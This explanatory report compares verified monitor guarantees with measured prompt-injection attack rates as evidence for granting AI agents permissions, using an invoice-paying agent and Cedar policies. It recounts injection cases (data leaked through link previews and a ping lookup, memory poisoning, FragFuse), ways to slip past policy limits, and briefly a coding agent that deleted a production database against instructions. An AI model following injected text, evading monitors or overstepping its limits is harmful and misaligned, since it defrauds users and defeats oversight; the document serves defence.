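# Verified security guarantees and measured attack rates as evidence for giving AI agents permissions

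## What the two kinds of evidence show

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions for a user. The user writes a request in ordinary language. The model responds with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, for example to send an email to a given address or transfer a sum to a given account. A program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model makes no more tool calls. An agent's permission is the set of tool calls it may make and data it may use, with any limits on them. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use and grants the permission.

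Granting an agent a permission is risky largely because agents read text that strangers wrote. A language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page or an email as one stream of text, and current models do not reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user.

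An attacker's gain depends on the agent's permissions. For payments, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a user who asks an agent to pay a bill saved as a file with an attacker who wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attacker's instructions can be in the bill itself. For accounts and data, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) collects eleven cases from real products. In one, a flaw in the DeepSeek platform let an attacker take over an account with a text file. The model decoded a script hidden in the file, the victim's browser ran it, and the attacker received the token that keeps the user logged in. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a malicious message could expose private email. When the user asked for a summary, the hidden instructions made Copilot search for sensitive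 information and put it in a harmless-looking link, which sent the information out when clicked.

### A claim about all behaviour and a claim about a sample

A deployer can train the model to resist injected instructions, place a monitor between the model and its tools, or do both. A monitor is a program outside the model that checks every tool call against a policy and allows or blocks it. The policy is a set of explicit, machine-readable rules for which calls to allow. The evidence for training differs in logical form from the evidence for a monitor.

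A monitor can support a verified guarantee, which is a statement, proved or exhaustively checked, that certain actions cannot happen under listed assumptions. Let X be the set of all inputs, meaning user requests and everything the agent might read. Let M be the set of all model behaviours, meaning every sequence of tool calls the model could request, and F the set of forbidden actions. Write E(x, m) for the actions that the system actually carries out. The guarantee is then:

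*For every x in X and every m in M, if the assumptions A hold, E(x, m) contains no element of F.*

The guarantee is strong because it holds for every m in M, including a model that an attacker controls completely. It therefore survives a successful injection, but it covers only F. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, found that the abuse that got past their strictest monitor stayed within the rules, for example a permitted report with false contents or a permitted email carrying a phishing link. The residual risk is the harm that remains possible when the monitor enforces the policy correctly.

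The guarantee also depends on its assumptions, A. Everything that must work correctly for it to hold (the monitor, the policy, the tools, often more) makes up the trusted base. For example, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, treat an agent's memory and tool descriptions as trustworthy and distrust only what the tools return. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, and the app kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker. A guarantee that assumed a clean memory would still have been valid, but it would not have prevented this attack.

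Tests of a trained model support a claim about a sample of attacks. A tester chooses a set D of attacks, runs n trials drawn from it and counts the k trials in which the attacker reached the goal. The attack success rate is p = k/n. It describes one model in one configuration against D, and it is hard to interpret unless the tester has defined a trial and a success. The rate can change with the number of attempts the attacker gets in a trial. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, gives an average rate of 57% over five attack goals with one attempt each, and 80% with 25 attempts. Definitions of success also differ. Debenedetti and colleagues check the final state of the environment for the attacker's goal, such as money gone from an account, while in the formal model of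 Ji and colleagues an attack succeeds only if the agent's sequence of calls equals the one the attacker wanted.

A single counterexample refutes a guarantee, while one more successful attack only changes a measured rate slightly. It matters more to an approver that a rate of zero over n trials does not guarantee security, because an attacker does not draw at random from the test distribution D and has every reason to look outside it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a checker that correctly refuses access 99% of the time, which leaves an attacker to search for the other 1%. They call the assurance from training a model never to do something "conditional and statistical" because it depends on the inputs and the surrounding context.

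A system can resist attacks fairly well even when the model inside it mostly obeys the attacker. Aljumaily and colleagues measured the two separately by running two small open models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, through 156 attack episodes each, behind a monitor that tied permissions to the user's task. The models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%. Because the attacks came from a fixed list, these results are also measured rates and don't prove a security guarantee.

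Measured attack rates cover some harms that security rules miss. Suppose a user asks an agent to recommend a hotel, and one hotel's listing contains an instruction to always pick that hotel. An agent that follows the instruction makes no forbidden call, so a monitor has nothing to block. Only testing how the model behaves gives evidence about such a case.

### Where the two claims come from

Verified guarantees are the older of the two kinds of evidence. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances, some of whom could write programs and attack the machine from within. The report recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that the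 mechanism be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough that its analysis and tests can be assured to be complete. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* he equated being small enough with being capable of proof, and credited the underlying concept to work by Lampson, by Graham and Denning, and by others. The commercial systems of the day fell far short of these requirements. One Honeywell operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, most of which ran with memory checks suspended.

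In the same report, Anderson questioned the value of tiger teams, which tested systems by trying to break into them, because the results depended on who was on the team. If a team failed to break in, the system's security was still unknown, although none of the known teams had failed. The same objection largely applies to attack success rates, but a modern benchmark can at least rank models because it runs the same attacks against many of them.

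In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles that writers on agent security still cite. Among them, complete mediation means checking every access, fail-safe defaults mean refusing any access that no rule permits, and least privilege means giving each program only the access its job needs. Economy of mechanism means keeping the checking code small enough for people to inspect line by line. They also defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing, which is close to what the word means for agents. They argued that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and that proving it means showing that one has anticipated every possible threat. They warned that a narrow focus on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat "may lead to false confidence in the system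 as a whole".

Attack success rates come from machine learning, where researchers compare models by scoring them on a common set of cases. Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, applied this practice to security. A static attack comes from a fixed list written without regard to the defence under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack against that defence until it works or the budget runs out. Debenedetti and colleagues observed that benchmarks in this field commonly include static attacks, and that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack without being robust. InjecAgent, an early benchmark for agents, had 1,054 fixed cases, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time.

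### AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, and both people who train models and people who build monitors now use it. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has working tools, dummy data, user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting.

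| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo checks outcomes with ordinary code, because a language model acting as judge might fall for the injection too. It reports three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task despite the attack and without harmful side effects, and the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The first two figures help reveal when an agent resists attacks only because it isn't capable enough to carry them out. In 2024, one travel attack never succeeded because it required two separate malicious acts and the model often managed only one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of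 Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a term for this kind of failure from another benchmark, WASP: "security by incompetence".

The original results are outdated for particular models, but one of them bears on permissions. A simple filter that made the model choose its tools before reading any untrusted data lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. In 17% of cases, the filter could not have helped, because the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

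Both kinds of evidence include results on AgentDojo, but the figures measure different things and can't be compared directly. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a task completion rate of 77% for CaMeL, a design that enforces rules outside the model, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL's security rests on proof. *SecPO* (2026) reports attack success rates of 8.8% for a model trained to resist injection and 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier trained model, under the strongest adaptive method its authors knew.

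AgentDojo has known weaknesses. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark also called AgentDyn, reports that AgentDojo tasks average only three steps. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes AgentDojo and competing benchmarks for template attacks and all-or-nothing scoring. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the injected text in the bill-paying task overwrote the bill, so an agent that ignored the attacker still could not pay. CAISI fixed bugs and added attacker goals such as mass theft of files, and by June 2026 *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counted over 900 pairings of user tasks and attacker goals. AgentDojo figures are therefore hard to compare when the benchmark version isn't given.

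### From inspected rules to incident records

Both kinds of evidence vary widely in strength. The least demanding form of guarantee is a set of rules that a competent person has read. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns written instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules. Security engineers can audit the result, an evaluator outside the model enforces it, and an error in the evaluator blocks the action. A reader can still miss flaws in the rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but let the network command `ping` run without it. An attacker could have the agent leak a secret by putting it in the address that `ping` looks up, even though the rule worked as written.

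Automatic analysis catches some mistakes that a reader would miss. For example, the verifier in the Cedar pipeline rejects rules that refer to entities that do not exist. A person must still judge whether a well-formed rule expresses what the deployer wanted.

Machine-checked proof is the most rigorous form of security guarantee. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove or refute the security of 25 exemplar agents. It also shows that a lock on an agent's actions must come before the agent first reads untrusted content. The framework covers only leaks through prompt injection, and only in agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted. It does not cover ordinary agents, in which the model chooses each call as it goes.

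Static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks, are the easiest way to measure an attack rate, but their results are also the most easily outdated by new attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's workspace, where the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers, who attack a system in order to test it, then wrote new attacks for the same model. The best of these attacks succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks that had not been used to develop them. Adaptive attacks like these have since broken most of the published defences that researchers have tried them on.

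*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on an open competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model fell at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The rates include every failed attempt, but those failures matter little to an attacker who has found an attack that works. Developers have since replaced those models, and the organisers have continued the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, along with a public bug bounty against agents in their production form.

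Incident records have no denominator, so they can't be used to calculate an attack rate. The eleven attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues describe show that attackers could cause harm through real products, but not how often they did. These attacks are useful evidence because they involve whole systems, including parts that a simulated bank leaves out, such as terminals, automatically loaded images and settings files.

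### What each party needs to know

A deployer needs to know how much harm the worst permitted action would do, and whether the agent can still do its job under the rules. Constraints on actions hold regardless of the model's reasoning, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, but they make the agent less flexible and sometimes remove its flexibility entirely. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that earlier tests of CaMeL on AgentDyn gave zero on every measure, meaning that no attack succeeded but the agent also completed no tasks.

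To check a security guarantee, an auditor needs the policy text, the list of assumptions, and evidence that every tool call passes through the monitor. Rerunning the test behind a measured attack rate requires the exact model version, the attack set, and the definition of success.

Insurers care about how often losses occur and how large they are. A guarantee can cap the size of a loss. An attack success rate is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, so an insurer would also need to know how many attempts a customer will face to estimate how often losses will occur. An average success rate also combines trivial harms with ruinous ones. CAISI's 57% average covered five attack goals, ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

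A regulator has to compare firms, but published results do not yet make that easy because studies of defences use different agents, attack sets and success criteria. MeriTalk reported that CAISI was still asking industry in January 2026 how it measures the security of its agents.

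## Writing a permission as a policy that can be checked

An approver usually receives a request for access as a sentence. Suppose a small firm wants an agent to pay supplier invoices under £1,000. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches each to a supplier in the firm's records, and calls a payment tool connected to the firm's bank account. The request doesn't specify who counts as a supplier, which bank account the money may go to, how much the agent may pay in a day, or whether it may edit the supplier records.

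### The invoice agent's policy

After some discussion the firm writes down four rules:

- The agent may pay only suppliers on a list, at bank details that a member of staff has verified with the supplier.
- Each payment must be under £1,000.
- Payments in one day must not exceed £3,000 in total.
- The agent may not add, change or delete payee records.

The last rule protects the first, because without it an injected instruction could get the agent to replace a supplier's bank details and then pay a real invoice to the attacker while staying within every other limit.

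The policy takes two statements in Cedar, an access-rule language developed by Amazon Web Services. The tool and field names are illustrative.

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"PayInvoice",
  resource == Account::"current"
)
when {
  resource.verifiedPayees.contains({
    payee: context.input.payee,
    bankDetails: context.input.bankDetails
  }) &&
  context.input.pence > 0 &&
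  context.input.pence < 100000 &&
  context.paidTodayPence + context.input.pence <= 300000
};

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"ChangePayee",
  resource
);
```

The `permit` statement allows a payment only if every condition after `when` holds. Amounts are in whole pence. The amount must exceed zero because a negative payment would lower the day's total and make room for more spending. Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, so the agent could not change payee records even without the second statement. The firm includes it because a `forbid` overrides every `permit`, so a `permit` added later by mistake would not reopen the records.

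The model fills in the payee, the bank details and the amount that these rules check, and a model under an attacker's control may fill in anything. The list of verified payees and the day's total must therefore come from the firm's own systems. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction in a shop's discount rule, which takes the order quantity from the model and the customer's tier from a signed login token that the model cannot alter. Cedar keeps no record between requests, so another program has to add up the day's payments and send the total to the monitor, and that program becomes part of the trusted base.

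### What a monitor can enforce

Some demands can't be written as rules that a monitor can enforce, however carefully someone words them. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider identified these demands for monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program before a step that would break the policy. A monitor for an agent usually refuses the call and lets the agent try something else. Schneider showed that also allowing this response does not change which policies are enforceable.

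Call one complete run of the system an execution. An enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

- It judges each execution by itself, without reference to what might have happened in other executions.
- Once a partial execution breaks the policy, nothing that follows can repair it.
- Every execution that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies of this form are called safety properties, which informally state that some definite bad thing never happens. "No payment to an unlisted payee" qualifies because a single call breaks it, and the monitor can recognise that call before it runs. The daily limit also qualifies, but the monitor must remember the running total. Schneider models such a monitor as an automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads each step and rejects any step for which its current state has no transition. For the daily limit, the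 state is the running total.

"Pay every invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because no finite run can violate it. However long the agent has delayed, it could still pay later. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because refusing tool calls does not keep the deadline from passing. The same limit applies in Schneider's payment example. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

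The firm might also want the text of one supplier's invoice to have no influence on what the agent pays another supplier. This information-flow requirement fails the first condition because the monitor observes only the run that took place. Checking whether the invoice influenced the payment would also require knowing what the agent would have done with a different invoice.

Suppose the agent also writes the owner a weekly summary of payments, and the firm requires the summary to be true. Sending a false summary is a specific bad step at an identifiable moment, so the requirement has the right logical form. But Schneider's automaton also needs a test that a program can compute from the current step, and no such general test exists for whether a paragraph of English is true.

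A deployer can often replace an unenforceable demand with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. Schneider's simplest automaton forbids sending any message after reading a file. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and rejects every send in the second state. This blocks one way the file's contents could leak, but it also blocks harmless messages, such as a note telling a supplier that payment is on its way. Schneider points out that, in the extreme case, a policy that forbids every execution satisfies any safety property.

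### Sorting demands by definition and enforcement

The approver can use Schneider's conditions to decide what to leave out of the monitor's rules, but the firm still wants a truthful summary. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) presents a framework from IBM Research that places such demands on two scales. A demand's definition ranges from strict, such as a list of forbidden words, to fuzzy, such as "prevent hateful speech". Its enforcement ranges from hard, which is deterministic and often backed by guarantees, to soft, where a trained model decides and may be wrong. The framework also records where in the system enforcement happens, for example inside the model or at the connection to a tool.

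Applied to the invoice agent, the framework gives roughly this result:

| The firm's demand | Definition | Suitable enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only listed suppliers at verified bank details | Strict | Hard: a rule at the payment tool |
| Stay under £1,000 a payment and £3,000 a day | Strict | Hard: a rule and a reliable running total |
| Keep bank details out of emails | Strict for known formats, otherwise fuzzy | Hard pattern matching, with a trained detector for the rest |
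| Hold back invoices that look suspicious | Fuzzy | Soft: a model's judgement, or a person's |
| Write a true summary | Fuzzy | Soft, except for the figures |

The exception in the last row matters because a program can check that the total in the summary equals the sum of the payments in the bank's log, and that every supplier named in the summary appears in the log. The firm can move those two requirements from soft to hard enforcement and leave only the wording to judgement.

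Baracaldo mainly warns against strict demands with soft enforcement, such as relying on the line "never pay more than £1,000" in an agent's instructions. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the model may or may not comply, and blames it for a case in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Using a second language model as the guard does not solve the problem. An attack called FragFuse, which splits a forbidden instruction into fragments and hides them among harmless text in the agent's long-term memory, has defeated three such guard systems as well as plain instructions.

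Instructing the agent to stay within the limit still helps it plan, because it will waste fewer calls on payments the monitor refuses. But an approver would be wrong to count that instruction as evidence for granting the permission.

### A commercial monitor

AWS sells a monitor that enforces Cedar rules on agents. It became generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The monitor sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools, so security staff can change the rules without editing the agent's code. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policy would refuse in every case, so the invoice agent would not see a tool for changing payees.

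In June 2026, Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reported that the product had added support for Guardrails, AWS's content filters. An approver who reads that a call "passed policy" therefore needs to know whether a Cedar rule or a filter made the decision, since only the Cedar rule supports a guarantee.

### What analysis of a policy can prove

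Cedar has no loops or stored state. This makes the language less expressive, but it also lets a program translate a whole policy into a logical formula and analyze every possible request at once.

Write Allow(r) for "the policy allows request r" and Listed(r) for "the payee and bank details in r are on the verified list". The firm wants to know that:

*For every payment request r, if Allow(r) then Listed(r).*

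An analyser checks this by looking for a counterexample, a request that satisfies Allow(r) but not Listed(r), because there are too many possible requests to test one by one. Only one statement in the invoice policy permits payments, and it requires the payee to be on the list in addition to its other conditions. The payee in a counterexample would have to be both on the list and off it, so no counterexample exists. This result holds for any payee, any amount and any list.

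If someone replaces the first `&&` in the policy with `||`, which means "or", the proof fails, because the policy would then allow a £900 payment to anyone as long as it kept the day's total within the limit. An analyser can find such mistakes by comparing two policies. AWS gives the example of a shop that blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then adds a condition so that the block applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The analysis reports the new policy as more permissive, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy refused, now gets the discount. The invoice firm could prove its claim about payees in the same way, by comparing its policy with a reference policy that allows every payment to a listed payee and no other payments.

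The analysis also finds rules that can never apply, rules that always apply, and rules that cancel each other. In another of AWS's examples, one rule allows refunds under $100 for gold customers, and a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each is sensible alone, but together they block every refund for gold customers.

AWS writes that organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". The analysis provides certainty about what the rules allow, but it can't check whether the rules match what the organisation intended. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) presents an early monitor whose rules cover sequences of tool calls. One rule is meant to stop an agent from sending email after it has read a document containing personal information, unless the recipient owns the document.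 As printed, the rule raises its error when the owner and the recipient are the same, so it would block email to the owner and allow email to anyone else. A search for contradictions or for rules that always apply would not find this mistake, because the reversed rule is consistent.

Two test cases would have exposed the error, one email to the owner and one to a stranger. Schneider recommends combining this sort of check with formal analysis by deriving consequences from the rules, running the rules on scenarios, and comparing the results with the informal requirement. For the invoice agent, someone who did not write the policy could list a dozen calls and the answer the firm expects for each. A payment of £999.99 to a listed supplier should pass. A payment of £1,000 should fail, and so should any payment to the same supplier at new bank details. The list will be incomplete, but it tests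 whether the policy matches what the firm intended, which the proof assumes.

### Translating written instructions into rules

Few small firms employ anyone who writes Cedar. AWS's product accepts rules in plain English, a language model translates them into Cedar, and the analyser checks the result. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, the June 2026 study of a Cedar pipeline from the company Sondera, gives the most detailed public account of how well such translation works.

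The pipeline takes an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and any written policy documents, and a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, drafts Cedar rules from them. A deterministic checker looks for syntax errors, mismatches with the tools, contradictions and rules with no effect, and returns the draft for up to three more attempts if it finds any. A smaller model then checks whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. The finished rules are hard, but whether they capture that meaning depends on soft enforcement at the drafting stage.

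Sondera's researchers tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records. Another research group had already written an 88-rule policy for the benchmark, with a language model's help, and had programmed 23 of the rules by hand. The pipeline translated the same policy. The other group's code also contained restrictions that were missing from the written policy, so Sondera's researchers had a model copy them to make the comparison fair. They then replayed recorded agent runs through the Cedar rules and counted the runs in which a rule blocked something.

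| Recorded runs | Agent's tools | Runs blocked | Blocked among runs that tried to write to a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | Raw web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary tasks | Typed tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary tasks | Typed tools with the 23 hand-written rules | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial prompts | Raw web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial prompts | Typed tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
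| Adversarial prompts | Typed tools with the 23 hand-written rules | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

The study presents the high block rates as evidence of coverage, and they show that the translated rules cover more than the 23 hand-written ones. But among runs that tried to write anything, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary ones and all 99 adversarial ones. A single rule forbidding all writes would have had a slightly higher block rate. The figures therefore give almost no evidence that the policy distinguishes attacks from ordinary work.

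Much of the blocking comes from two rules that require the user's confirmation before any write, each of which fired 416 times, more than any other rule. These refusals may well be correct under the written policy. A live agent could have asked for confirmation and carried on, but a replay of old runs cannot show whether it would have. The researchers say they measured coverage, not usefulness, and they report from field testing that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch protection off.

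The published rules also cover only part of the written medical policy. Whole sections, including those on how the agent presents itself and how it reasons about a case, have no Cedar rules because no program can test them from a tool call. A rule against helping to re-identify patients is missing for the same reason. An approver who receives a translated policy should ask for a list of the sentences that were left out, because those requirements still apply and need soft enforcement or a person to check them.

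### Signed payment mandates

A monitor inside the firm protects only the firm, and a bank or a merchant has no reason to trust it. Payment companies have therefore designed permissions that outsiders can check. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

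The permission takes the form of a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be open, meaning that it sets limits for a purchase nobody has chosen yet, or closed, meaning that it approves one particular purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how they work together when the user is absent:

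1. The agent drafts open mandates containing the user's limits and the agent's own public key.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen that must run without a language model, shows the limits to the user, confirms the user's identity and signs the mandates.
3. The agent later assembles an order, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout with its items and prices.
4. The agent signs closed mandates, each tied to that checkout by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
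5. The credential provider, which holds the user's card or other means of payment, checks the payment mandate against the limits and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.

If the user is present, they approve the finished order on the trusted surface, and the open mandates are unnecessary. In both cases, ordinary code must do the checking, even at a company that uses agents for everything else.

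Several of the invoice firm's rules have counterparts in AP2. Its *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the amount, the total budget, the execution date and how often the agent may reuse the mandate, and it can restrict payments to a list of payees. The budget covers the whole mandate, so a daily limit would probably need a new mandate each day. The rule against changing payee records has no counterpart, because editing a record is not a payment. The firm may also have to wait for AP2 to support bank transfers, which many suppliers expect. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an initial version built for payments such as cards, with real-time bank transfers on the roadmap.

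Mastercard developed a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. Merchants and card issuers can check the record, and the parties can use it in a dispute. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead identifies the agent making a request. According to the payments vendor Eco, the protocol signs the agent's identity into the headers of web requests, which AP2 does not do.

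Fourez asks how anyone can know that an agent is doing exactly what its user asked and nothing more. A valid signature proves only that the holder of a certain key approved certain limits, and the accompanying checks prove only that the purchase falls within them. A dishonest merchant can sign a checkout for goods that it will never send. An agent influenced by an attacker can choose the worst of the permitted suppliers without invalidating the mandate. The agent also drafts the limits, so a user who approves them without reading closely has signed the agent's version of the request. An individual draft posted at the IETF, the internet standards body, adds that Verifiable Intent's limits cover the transaction but not outside conditions, such as whether the source of funds has any money in it.

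Limiting reuse of a mandate is harder. Under AP2, an agent must not present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. This rule stops one approval from paying for several orders only if the agent obeys it, and the protocol elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A budget or a limit on repeat payments works only if whoever checks the mandate keeps a record of its earlier uses. An approver therefore needs to know which company keeps that record and whether all the checkers share it. Payment rules separately determine who bears the loss from a misdirected payment.

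Mastercard says the decisive challenge of agent commerce is translating delegated intent into enforceable constraints before money moves. Signatures protect those constraints as they pass from one company to the next, but the firm granting the permission still has to choose them well.

### How policies go wrong

The invoice policy above has at least one rule that is too broad. An attacker who controls a listed supplier's mailbox could send an invoice for £2,400 with a note asking for three payments of £800. Each payment is under £1,000, the payee is on the list, and the day's total stays under £3,000, so the policy allows all three. The firm meant the £1,000 limit to apply to each invoice but wrote it to apply to each payment. To enforce the limit the firm intended, the monitor would need the invoice's number and total from a source other than the model, and a record of what the firm has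 already paid against that invoice. Deciding whether to approve the permission includes estimating how much the firm should expect to lose through gaps like this.

A policy's default rule can also make a permission too broad. The medical policy in Sondera's study allows every action by default and then lists exceptions. Whoever wrote it had to foresee each kind of harm, and the agent could use any new tool as soon as someone installed it. The invoice policy denies every action by default, so the agent can't use a new tool until someone writes a rule allowing it.

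Rules that are too tight cause harm more slowly. At the end of the month the firm may owe ten suppliers £600 each, but the daily limit will allow only five payments. The firm can send refused payments to a person for approval, but AWS warns that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve without looking. If staff approve the same kind of payment every month, the firm should change the rule, because staff who are used to clicking "yes" will also approve a fraudulent invoice.

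A correct rule cannot stop a tool call that bypasses the monitor. AWS enforces its rules only on traffic that passes through its gateway. If the invoice agent also has a web browser logged in to the firm's bank account, or a command line on a machine that stores the bank's access key, it can pay anyone without calling the payment tool. Schneider pointed out that the rule against sending messages after reading a file prohibits what it appears to prohibit only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending, some of which may be deep inside the system.

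Balunović and colleagues found a hidden route for leaking data in two widely used agent products. A user asked the agent to summarize customer feedback from a spreadsheet and send the summary to them in a private Slack message. One piece of feedback contained an instruction to add a link whose address encoded the document's contents. The agent sent the message only to its user, but Slack automatically opened the link to show a preview, which sent the contents to the attacker's server. The companies fixed the flaw. A rule that checked only the recipient would have allowed the message, so the researchers' rule forbids the agent from sending a Slack message with previews on after it has read a document.

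An agent may also be able to get around its policy by delegating. If the invoice agent can hand work to a second agent with wider permissions, it can ask that agent to change the payee record. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes that each delegated task carry a signed policy allowing only what both the parent's policy and the task's requested policy allow, so permissions can't expand along the chain. AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation between agents.

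The monitor and the tool can also interpret the same arguments differently. The invoice policy sets its limit in pence, so it allows an amount of 99,999, meaning £999.99. If the payment tool takes amounts in pounds, the firm pays £99,999. No analysis of the Cedar rules would reveal this mismatch, because the rules are correct for amounts in pence.

Sondera's medical rules contain subtler cases. One rule is meant to stop searches that name no patient. It looks for the text `"patient_id":null` in the call, so it does not match a call that leaves the field out. Another rule checks the code that identifies a drug. A record may list several codes for the same drug, but the rule checks only the first, and according to a comment in the published file, codes in a different order could evade it. The researchers checked only the first code to match the other group's code, and each recorded run had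 only one drug code, so the test could not have exposed the problem.

Timing creates a similar mismatch. Suppose the agent has paid £2,600 today and sends two requests for £400 at the same moment. If the monitor reads the total for both before it records either, each appears to bring the day's total to exactly £3,000, so the monitor approves both and the firm pays out £3,400. To prevent this, the program that keeps the total has to reserve the money in the same step as the check.

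UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, requires every party to put the data into one standard form before signing or checking it, so that a change in spacing or field order can't alter the result. The firm can get a similar benefit inside its own system if the monitor parses each call once and passes the parsed version, with named units and no unexpected fields, to the payment tool instead of the model's original text.

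## Reading a security proof for an agent

The analysis of a Cedar policy proves facts about the rules. Several research groups have gone further and proved facts about agents that run under rules, and a vendor may sell such an agent as "provably secure". The proofs can run to tens of thousands of lines, but an approver doesn't need to follow them line by line. A proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, does that more reliably than a person. The approver's job is to read the theorem, the statement that the proof establishes, and to find four things:

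- the property, meaning what exactly cannot happen
- the attacker, including what the attacker controls and can see
- the assumptions that must hold in the deployed system
- the artefact, which may be a mathematical model of an agent, the program that runs it, or the plan for a single task

A correct theorem can still be useless to a buyer if any of these fails to match the buyer's agent.

### Why noninterference is too strict

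PlanTERS is a good proof to practise on because it states all four in detail. Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey presented it in November 2026 in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. It covers agents that plan before they act. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote. A language model then does the steps that need one, such as summarising an email, and a monitor allows or denies each tool call. An injection succeeds if an instruction in the email leads the model to make a call that isn't in the plan or to corrupt a value that the plan uses later.

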